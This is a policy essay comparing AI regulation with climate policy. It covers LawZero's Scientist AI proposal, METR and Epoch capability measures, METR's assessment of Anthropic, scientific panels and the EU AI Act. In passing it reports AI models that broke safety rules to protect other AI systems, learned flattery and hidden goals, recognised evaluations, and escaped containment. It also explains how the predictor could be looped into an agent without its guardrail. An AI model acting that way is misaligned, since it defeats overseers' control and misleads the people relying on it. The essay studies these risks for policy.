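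A substitute has to provide enough of the service at a tolerable extra cost, prevent much of the harm, and survive competition from companies that sell the dangerous version. Suppose a safer system costs a company $1 million a year more than a rival product and cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. The accident would do $1 billion of damage, of which the company would pay $50 million. On average, the safer system prevents $9 million of damage a year but saves the company only $450,000, so the company buys the dangerous one.

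If the extra cost fell below $450,000, the company would switch without a law, as many electricity companies now choose solar power. Between $450,000 and $9 million, it would switch only if a law required it, but the law would be worth having, as it was for CFCs. Newman doubted that safe AI would ever be cheaper than unsafe AI. He may be right, but on this reasoning switching to safe AI can be worthwhile even if it costs more.

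*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse by people, misalignment (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and systemic risks such as mass unemployment. A substitute could remove one of these risks without changing the others.

### How Scientist AI would work

The most fully worked-out alternative is the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the 2024 international report on AI safety, and his colleagues. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that the worst dangers come from combining great intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. Scientist AI would have great intelligence but no goals. It could help researchers form and test hypotheses, check the actions of other AI systems, and assist in building more advanced AI safely. They hope, as in the Montreal argument,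 that governments will find it easier to agree on limits for the riskier kind of AI if people can get many of AI's benefits from the safer kind.

In their view, current training can give models unwanted goals in two ways. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and a model rewarded for answers people like may learn to pursue approval. *AI Safety* (2026) mentions models that broke safety rules to protect other AI systems. No user had asked them to do so, which makes imitation a plausible explanation, though not the only one.

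The core of the new design is a predictor that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. An ordinary language model instead calculates the probability that particular words come next, so it can assign a high probability to a falsehood that people often repeat.

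Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest technical description. Training would start by sorting the data. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would count as facts, and nearly everything else would be recorded as something somebody said. For example, "the earth is flat" would become "someone wrote on this website that the earth is flat". That record is true, and the predictor would treat the earth's shape as an unknown to estimate.

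The predictor then learns to weigh explanations for the data it has been given. Suppose it starts by giving a claim a 50 percent chance of being true, and a writer makes such claims 90 percent of the time when they are true and 30 percent of the time when they are false. Seeing the writer make the claim should raise its probability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. If the claim came instead from an advertiser who would have made it whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 50 percent. Both results follow from Bayes' rule, and the predictor is trained to give the probabilities that the rule would produce from the whole body of data.

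The developers would also have to train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that happened as a result of its answers, which Bengio and his colleagues call consequence-invariance. Otherwise the predictor could have an incentive to make its predictions come true, like a footballer on the Brazil team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly. It could still forecast the effects of an answer if someone asked.

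Separate software would use those forecasts as a guardrail. Say a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin, and the predictor puts the chance at 55 percent. Before releasing that figure, the software compares the predicted probability of serious harm if the user sees it with the probability if the user does not. If those probabilities were 30 percent and 1 percent, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, and the software would withhold it.

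### The safety argument and its gaps

Even with honest training, chance might produce a predictor that hides dangers. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues puts a ceiling on the probability of this:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

All possible predictors are grouped by their training score, before training has favoured any of them. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000.

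The inequality is only useful if both R and C are small. C should be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results. The argument for a small R is that a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate danger repeatedly in a coordinated way. If a plan needed 20 underestimates, and each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10^20. But one gap in the training data could lower all 20 estimates at once. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover that case, because it measures danger against the best conclusions anyone could draw from the data, and those could be wrong.

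The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. A neural network may also contain information that never appears in its explanations. The design makes the predictor state its reasons as sentences and checks that their probabilities are consistent. This should expose some hidden reasoning but, according to the paper, does not fully solve the problem.

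### What LawZero had built by late 2026

LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists and had about 40 staff in July 2026. Canadian and German ministers had discussed working with it in February (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*), and in September it announced up to C$300 million from the two countries (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for a Berlin office and a Canadian computing partnership (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). It is a large sum for a safety nonprofit, but less than 1 percent of what OpenAI was seeking from private investors that autumn.

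LawZero has published a theory and a plan for testing it, but no product. The whole design depends on the data-sorting step, and the 2026 paper lists what that step must achieve but doesn't give a finished method. The first working products, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini, are due in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic Canadian magazine article.

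A guardrail for other companies' agents is more like a scrubber, the equipment that removes sulphur from a coal plant's smoke, than a solar panel. It would make the existing technology less harmful, at some extra cost, rather than replace it. *AI Safety* gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Scientist AI would forecast the consequences, but the operator would still need independent checks and a way to stop the agent. Scrubbers did a great deal of good, but mostly where the law required power companies to cut sulphur emissions.

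### Users who want agents

An accurate forecaster would be valuable in medicine or engineering, but many customers want software that does the work for them. A bank that wants its records moved to a new database, for example, needs more than the probability that a given method would succeed. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2025 that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that act more independently.

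LawZero proposes to put the agency outside the predictor, in software that people can inspect, and to have the guardrail check each action. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as a current direction of research. These extensions might work well, but the published safety argument covers only the predictor, so adding them would bring LawZero closer to what customers want by going beyond what it has tried to prove safe.

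LawZero's managers have not decided what they will sell. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) quotes a vice-president, Catherine Saine, calling a completely new rival to ChatGPT a "maybe". Sam Ramadori, who runs LawZero with Bengio, said the staff would still celebrate if other companies' models became nearly as safe and nobody bought LawZero's product.

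Other people could also build an agent from the predictor, whatever LawZero intends, by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying out that action and reporting what happened. A short program could run that loop thousands of times an hour. The 2025 proposal acknowledges this danger and says that preventing it will take security measures and laws as well as guardrails. Someone who stole the predictor could leave the guardrail out. Clean energy never needed this kind of protection, because nobody can convert a solar panel into a coal plant. Scientist AI might make regulation easier to accept, but it would still need some regulation to stay safe.

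### Narrow systems

A narrow system does one kind of task. AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins, has given biologists more than 200 million predicted structures. It can't write an email or plan a cyberattack. In 2025, Bengio and his colleagues mentioned specialisation as one way to make AI less dangerous.

Narrow AI is probably the safest option for avoiding loss of control, and a good narrow system, such as AlphaFold, can do its task superbly. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and few problems have comparable data. A company that wanted to replace a general model would need dozens of narrow ones, and would still have nothing to handle the odd jobs that none of them covered.

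Using narrow systems also does little to prevent deliberate misuse in their own field. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had reversed the safety setting on a program for designing medicines. In less than six hours, it suggested 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Newsom was right about cases like this when he warned that small specialised models could be dangerous.

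### The same capability, better aligned

The most attractive substitute would be a frontier model that reliably followed its developers' intentions and did everything today's models do, so customers would give up nothing by switching.

Alignment work has sometimes made AI models more appealing to users. In 2022 OpenAI trained a small model on human preferences, and people preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Competition would make AI safe if all alignment work had this effect, but the people in that experiment could judge only what they saw. Bengio blames training on approval for flattery and hidden goals, so the same method can make a model both more pleasant and harder to trust. Customers will pay for a model that seems reliable, and most of them cannot check whether it is.

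Insurers may be able to create demand for safer AI. Patriquin reports that large insurance companies have balked at covering losses from AI, and a customer who needs cover has a reason to pay for safety that only an expert can verify. In the example of the company choosing between two systems, stricter insurance or liability would make the company pay a larger share of the damage and make the safer system easier to sell.

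It is harder to tell how well the experts themselves understand these models. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model to find out what it has learned and why it acts as it does. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to more practical safety work.

Partly understanding how a model works can help developers catch problems they would otherwise miss, but nobody can yet inspect a frontier model and certify that it has no dangerous goals. LawZero hopes to avoid this problem by training a predictor to have no goals from the start, though it would also have to show that the predictor's explanations left out nothing important.

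| Candidate | Service | Extra cost | Harm prevented | Resistance to being undercut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Forecasts, hypotheses and checks on other systems | Unknown, since no product exists | Hidden goals in the predictor, if the assumptions hold; some misuse | Weak among customers who want agents; better as a guardrail that the law requires |
| Narrow systems | Excellent for single tasks with plenty of data | Separate data and training for each task | Most loss of control; little misuse in their own field | Weak wherever a general model does the task well enough |
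| Better-aligned frontier models | Nearly everything | Research, monitoring and some harmless requests refused | Uncertain, because nobody can fully verify it | Moderate; rivals can skip the safety work that customers don't see |

None of the three has reached the position solar power was in by 2019. Better alignment is the easiest to sell but the hardest to verify, so it is a poor basis for a law until testing improves. The guardrail looks more like the replacements for CFCs in 1986, in that engineers think they can build it within a few years but it may need a rule to find buyers. Canada and Germany have so far paid for research, but neither has guaranteed LawZero customers in the way that Germany guaranteed them to owners of solar panels.

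### Keeping the models people already have

One reply is that AI needs no substitute. Closing a coal plant without replacing it leaves people without electricity, but a ban on training more powerful models would leave every existing model running. Programmers would keep their coding tools, and students would keep their AI tutors. Many businesses are still working out how to use the models they have, so the benefits would keep growing for some time.

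AI differs from energy in this respect, but a freeze would still have drawbacks. Better models might find treatments sooner or repair software before criminals attack it. Investors have also paid for data centres because they expect better models, and the pacing that several company leaders endorsed in September would disappoint some of them even without a ban. People defend growth they expect as well as things they own. In 1992 industrial countries aimed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. This required little more than stopping the growth in emissions, yet American emissions still rose by more than a tenth.

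Suppose the next generation of models would save 100,000 lives a year through better medicine, so a two-year freeze would mean 200,000 more deaths. Suppose also that those models have some chance of killing all eight billion people, and that two more years of safety research would halve that chance. The freeze would save lives on balance if the original chance is above one in 20,000. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is far above that threshold, while Huang's is zero. If researchers learned nothing in those two years, the freeze would only postpone the danger while patients went without the new treatments.

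A freeze would also preserve the dangers of existing models, including unreleased models that companies use internally. It would work only if rivals froze too, since a country that kept going could gain a strategic advantage.

The lack of substitutes could become a serious obstacle to a limit on training, but it explains little of the delay so far. SB 1047 would have kept a model off the market only if its risk was unreasonable, and SB 53 requires documents from companies. Neither would have taken away a tool that people were already using, and Newsom did not object in his veto message that Californians would have nothing to use instead. The June export order did take tools away, including one that some companies relied on to defend their computers. Anthropic's promises may have mattered more to the decision to restore access, but this is the only case where the lack of a substitute could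 have helped to loosen a binding rule.

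## The search for an AI counterpart to the temperature record

When Germany began guaranteeing prices for solar power in 2000, an official weighing the expense could consult two long records. The air held about 370 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up from 316 in 1959, and the 1990s had been the warmest decade since thermometer records began. An official considering a limit on AI in 2026 could find many figures but no signal, meaning a repeated public measurement that experts on different sides accept as showing whether a danger is growing.

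### Carbon dioxide and temperature

The American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide, a cause of warming, on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in 1958. Within a few years his readings showed that it was building up. Scientists detected a human influence on temperature itself much later. In the meantime, Charney's estimate of about 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide let scientists turn Keeling's readings into a rough forecast.

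Critics attacked the temperature record several times. In the 1990s, satellite data compiled by John Christy and Roy Spencer, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, seemed to show hardly any warming. Other scientists found that the two had not accounted for the satellites slowly losing height, and in 2005 another team found an error in how they adjusted for the time of day. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the thermometer records, started a new analysis, partly funded by a foundation set up by the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. His team found about the same warming as everyone else, and he said so publicly. These arguments ended because people who distrusted a result could get the data and redo the work.

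AI has several candidates for a record of the cause. One is the computing power that developers use in training, which California's law uses for its threshold, though it measures only an input to the model. Others measure what models can do. AI has no agreed record of the effect, meaning harm or loss of control. It also has no equivalent of Charney's 3°C that would convert a rise in ability into an expected amount of harm.

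### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt has compared METR's chart to Keeling's. METR followed five steps to produce the estimates it published up to May 2026.

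1. Staff assembled 228 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, each with a program that checks whether the answer is right.
2. They paid skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they could, usually about four attempts per task, and averaged the successful times. They used a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. For 29 percent of the tasks they had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure.
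3. They ran each AI model on each task, normally six times, and recorded how often it succeeded.
4. They fitted a curve for each model to show how its chance of success, *p*, falls as the human time, *t*, rises:

 log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here α reflects how capable the model is, and β how steeply its success drops each time the tasks double in length. The researchers then find the length at which *p* is 50 percent, where the left side is zero and log₂ *t* = α/β.

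Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. For an 80 percent chance of success, the log-odds of success must be log 4, or about 1.39, so the tasks must be 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter, or about 48 minutes long. A customer who needs software to work four times out of five would therefore find the model much less useful than its four-hour horizon suggests.

The name also misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, since models usually finish several times faster. Nor does it mean that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had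 mixed results on the rest.

GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. According to a report in The Information, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update of 20 November that added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

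METR needed those tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent range from 5.3 to 66. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, with a range from 8.5 to 55, but according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR marked everything above 16 hours as unreliable, whereas Keeling's instrument never reached the limit of what it could measure.

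The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time is 196 days if the series starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 (with a range from 107 to 161), and 89 days if it starts in 2024. All three describe very fast growth, but the choice between them makes a considerable difference to a forecast. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in the human timings, and the doubling times changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

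### Disputes about the time horizon

Those human timings are sparsest for the longest tasks, where they matter most. In the version METR released in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR changed the set that month, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent, although neither model had changed.

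Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, estimated from the models' results how hard each task was for AI, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. By contrast, a part per million of carbon dioxide is the same quantity at any level. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

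Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that AI ability has no scale comparable to degrees Celsius. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of a little over five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, added nearly seven. If each extra hour meant the same amount of progress, this step would have been bigger than all earlier progress in AI put together, which hardly anyone believes. Lewis concludes that the available measures can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

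METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in that they come with clear instructions and answers a program can check. METR's staff compare them to jobs for a newly hired worker who doesn't know the project. The November update included some tasks where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's employees considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

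The technology writer Ramez Naam makes the boldest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Some of the gap may come from Naam's method, because METR had not measured those models and Naam had to estimate their horizons from another index, but a gap this large is hard to attribute entirely to the method.

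The horizon still has some use. Like atmospheric carbon dioxide, it has risen steeply, and the rise appears in every reanalysis. But a model that can do a week's programming has the same horizon whether it uses that skill to repair a hospital's software or to break into it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group, takes a different approach. Its index, which it describes in Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, much as an IQ score combines several kinds of puzzle. The formula, as Lewis sets it out, is

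score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates good models from bad ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. If α is 1, a model exactly as capable as the benchmark is difficult scores 50 percent. One unit above gives 73 percent, and two units 88. Epoch has the scores and works backwards, looking for the values of C, D and α that fit all the models and benchmarks best.

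Harder tests can replace those that models have mastered, so the index doesn't hit a ceiling as METR's tasks did. By November 2026 the highest score was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 150 for GPT-5. The units are arbitrary. Epoch originally scored GPT-5 at 2.7, then changed the scale.

The drawback is that the size of each step depends on the choice of an S-shaped curve. Under that curve, going from 50 to 73 percent counts as the same improvement as going from 73 to 88, but other curves fit the data about as well. Lewis's more serious worry is that benchmark writers aim their tests at the models of the day. If new tests separate current models ever more finely, the index can keep climbing steadily while real progress slows. It could also hide a real acceleration.

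A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from Epoch's office. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Counting harm

A record of AI's effects would count the harm it causes, and several groups try to keep one. The usual source is the AI Incident Database, a public collection that draws mostly on news stories. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023.

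That increase can't show whether AI became more dangerous, because nobody divides the number of incidents by how much people used AI. Aviation authorities, by contrast, count accidents per flight. If AI incidents double in a year while use triples, each use becomes a third less likely to end in an incident, so both sides of an argument can cite an accurate figure. The database also mixes fake celebrity videos with car crashes, and its total rises whenever journalists take more interest in AI.

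A count of small incidents may also reveal little about large ones. A record with no catastrophes doesn't help much either. If catastrophes happened at random at a steady rate of one a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of three years passing without one. Three years without a catastrophe therefore rule out only rates above one a year, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. This calculation assumes a steady rate, but the rate would change if the models were improving.

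Researchers can test for dangerous abilities before anyone is hurt. The virology results of 2025 came from such tests and changed what companies did. But Casper and colleagues cite a review of harmlessness benchmarks which found that many track a model's general ability more than its safety. Those benchmarks are another measure of the cause of the risk rather than its effects. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested, a problem that carbon dioxide measurements don't have, so a good result may not describe how the model behaves for customers.

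Reports of people misusing AI come closer to measuring the danger itself. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations analysis that in September 2026 Anthropic described users in unnamed countries who had tried to get Claude's help with research relevant to biological weapons. But Anthropic could report only what it had noticed and chosen to publish, and other companies may be noticing less.

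Loss of control is even harder to count. Martin credits the break-in at Hugging Face with much of the alarm among experts that summer, but one event can't show a trend. Several developers disclosed containment failures over the summer, and nobody outside the companies knows whether failures had become more common or companies had become more willing to report them. A usable time series would need a common definition of an escape, a count by someone other than the developer, and a record of how many hours the agents ran.

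### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The closest anyone has come to an outside measurement of a frontier company's progress is a METR assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models.

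They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

The main measurement behind this was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from every developer included, the figure was 1.4. If Lewis is right that the units of such an index are not equal, the "twice as fast" result is partly due to how the index is scaled.

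Readers can't settle the matter by checking the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, to say whether its own conclusions depended on the removed material, and to state its overall conclusions freely.

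Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Naam calls them irresponsible. I think Anthropic's explanation deserves more respect than that, because a document showing how one company doubled its speed could help its rivals do the same, which would make the problem worse. Climate scientists never faced this difficulty, since publishing readings from Mauna Loa doesn't add to warming. But Anthropic could give the same explanation if it were hiding something embarrassing, and outsiders have no way to tell whether it is.

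An earlier episode gives some reason for suspicion. In its public risk report that August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true factor might plausibly be over two already. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public sentence was defensible, but it would have given readers a very different impression from "about two".

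A factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used it as a threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated if the company observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the doubling to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence, but thought Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

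METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning line (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's February report, finding in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because a staff survey had too few respondents and asked questions that were too coarse.

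Outside evaluators can catch a developer's mistakes, but they work on terms the developer sets. According to METR's website, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon are among the companies that have given it access and free use of their models. Any of these companies could stop doing so. Exxon had no such control over what Keeling published, even though it could keep quiet about its own scientists' projections.

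Capable readers can still draw opposite conclusions from the public evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took the assessment to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. Twelve days later, Naam argued from the OpenAI and Google data that AI was improving far more slowly than such forecasts implied. They may be measuring different things, with Mowshowitz looking at the speed of research on clear tasks and Naam at how much office work AI can take over. If there were an accepted signal, they would at least be arguing about the same number.

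### Three scientific panels

Climate policy also had an official body to interpret the measurements, the IPCC, which two UN agencies created in 1988. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists review published research and state how confident they are in their main findings, and then governments approve the summary line by line.

Government approval of IPCC summaries is slow and sometimes absurd. In Madrid in November 1995, the draft said that the evidence pointed to an "appreciable" human influence on climate. Delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait objected, and the meeting considered many other adjectives before the chairman, Bert Bolin, suggested "discernible". But governments that had agreed to the word could not easily dismiss the finding afterwards as only the opinion of some scientists. By 2021 they had approved a sentence calling human influence on warming unequivocal.

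The nearest AI equivalent is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England, and which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. About 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers to comment on drafts, but the writers had the final say. METR's time horizon is a key reference for the report, according to the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*.

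| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two UN agencies, 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | 234 for the 2021 volume on physical science | 96 experts in 2025, more than 100 in 2026 | 40 members with three-year terms |
| Governments' say over the text | Line-by-line approval of the summary | Comments from nominated advisers | Appointment of members, but no line-by-line approval |
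| Frequency | Full assessment every five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |

The 2025 edition calls the difficulty of acting on thin evidence the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a new ability may arrive before society has prepared for it. This is a fairer statement of the problem than either side usually gives in arguments over the demand for proof, though it leaves open which mistake a government should prefer.

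The experts largely agreed that AI was improving quickly in mathematics, programming and science, and that companies could no longer rule out that some models would help novices make biological weapons. They openly disagreed about how likely a loss of control was. In 2025 some considered it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition described early signs of the relevant abilities, but experts still had no consensus on the odds.

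Charney's group could express its disagreements as an error of 1.5°C either way in its warming estimate, because everyone's estimate was on the same scale. Judgments of AI risk such as "implausible" and "likely" can't be averaged into anything a legislature could use.

The International AI Safety Report also has less political weight. Governments never approved its wording, so they can ignore it without contradicting themselves. Time magazine reported that the United States declined to back the second edition after supporting the first.

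The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate, covering opportunities as well as risks, but it is limited to civilian AI, which excludes the strategic uses that matter most to the United States and China. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Like the IPCC, the panel is supposed to summarise existing research without recommending policies. It can give countries that build no frontier models a common account of the evidence, but it cannot make companies hand over data.

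### What AI researchers expect

Without a measurement, people often ask experts instead. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than two-thirds of respondents still thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

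These answers show that worry about extinction isn't confined to a fringe, but they are much less useful as estimates. The median answer was 5 percent when respondents were asked about extinction or a similar permanent loss of power from any future advance in AI. Other respondents were asked only about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 percent, even though the narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it.

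The answers about timing contradicted each other even more. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for every job until 2116. A job is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year difference mostly shows how unsettled these opinions are. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, and the survey is now three years old, a long time in a field where the horizon has been doubling several times a year.

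Surveys also find that nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, but that agreement came after the measurements and is based on evidence that anyone can look up. AI researchers are being asked for their judgement in place of evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### Whether a better record would speed up regulation

Climate history gives some reason to doubt that a good AI counterpart to the temperature record would change much. Keeling's curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide had been rising for 47 years when the first binding limits on emissions took effect. Republican voters became less convinced of warming even as the temperature record grew longer and clearer.

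The ozone layer is the best counterexample. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1970s. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. But negotiators had been working towards a treaty before the discovery, and scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the loss. The measurement made a treaty more urgent at a time when substitutes for CFCs were already within reach.

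Measurements had more effect once a treaty existed. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the air, at Mauna Loa and elsewhere, was falling so slowly that someone had to be making it again. Other scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and none of this work required permission to visit a factory. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon dropped.

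A limit on AI would need a measure like the temperature record from the day it took effect. Suppose Congress adopted a speed limit of the kind Amodei proposed, forbidding any company to improve its models at more than one and a half times the old pace. Whether Anthropic would have been breaking that law depends on which reasonable analysis of METR's figures is used. A company could also change its apparent pace without changing its research, by holding back a finished model or releasing it in several small steps.

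Less demanding rules can work without an agreed measure of AI capability. Even without one, a company can report that a model has escaped or give an outside evaluator access. The lack of a counterpart to the temperature record is therefore a real obstacle to limiting how fast AI advances, but it doesn't give companies much reason to oppose a duty to report escapes.

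## The EU AI Act and the speed of AI progress

The European Union adopted binding rules for the most capable AI models without an agreed measure of how dangerous they are. Like California's law, the EU AI Act uses computing power to decide which models get the strictest duties. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, and could not enforce the rules for those models until August 2026.

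The EU AI Act's first binding duties took effect 26 months after the statement of May 2023. The climate equivalent, the Kyoto Protocol, took effect 26 years after Charney's estimate. Europe was quick in calendar time, but AI changed far more in those 26 months than the climate did in a comparable period.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

The Commission's first draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set heavy requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For chatbots, it required little more than telling people that they were talking to a machine. It had no separate rules for models that can be used for almost anything.

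OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A week later, national governments agreed a position that mentioned general-purpose AI but left the details to be settled later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the underlying models in the law itself. That November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. France and Germany each had a promising company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. In December negotiators kept the duties but left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted.

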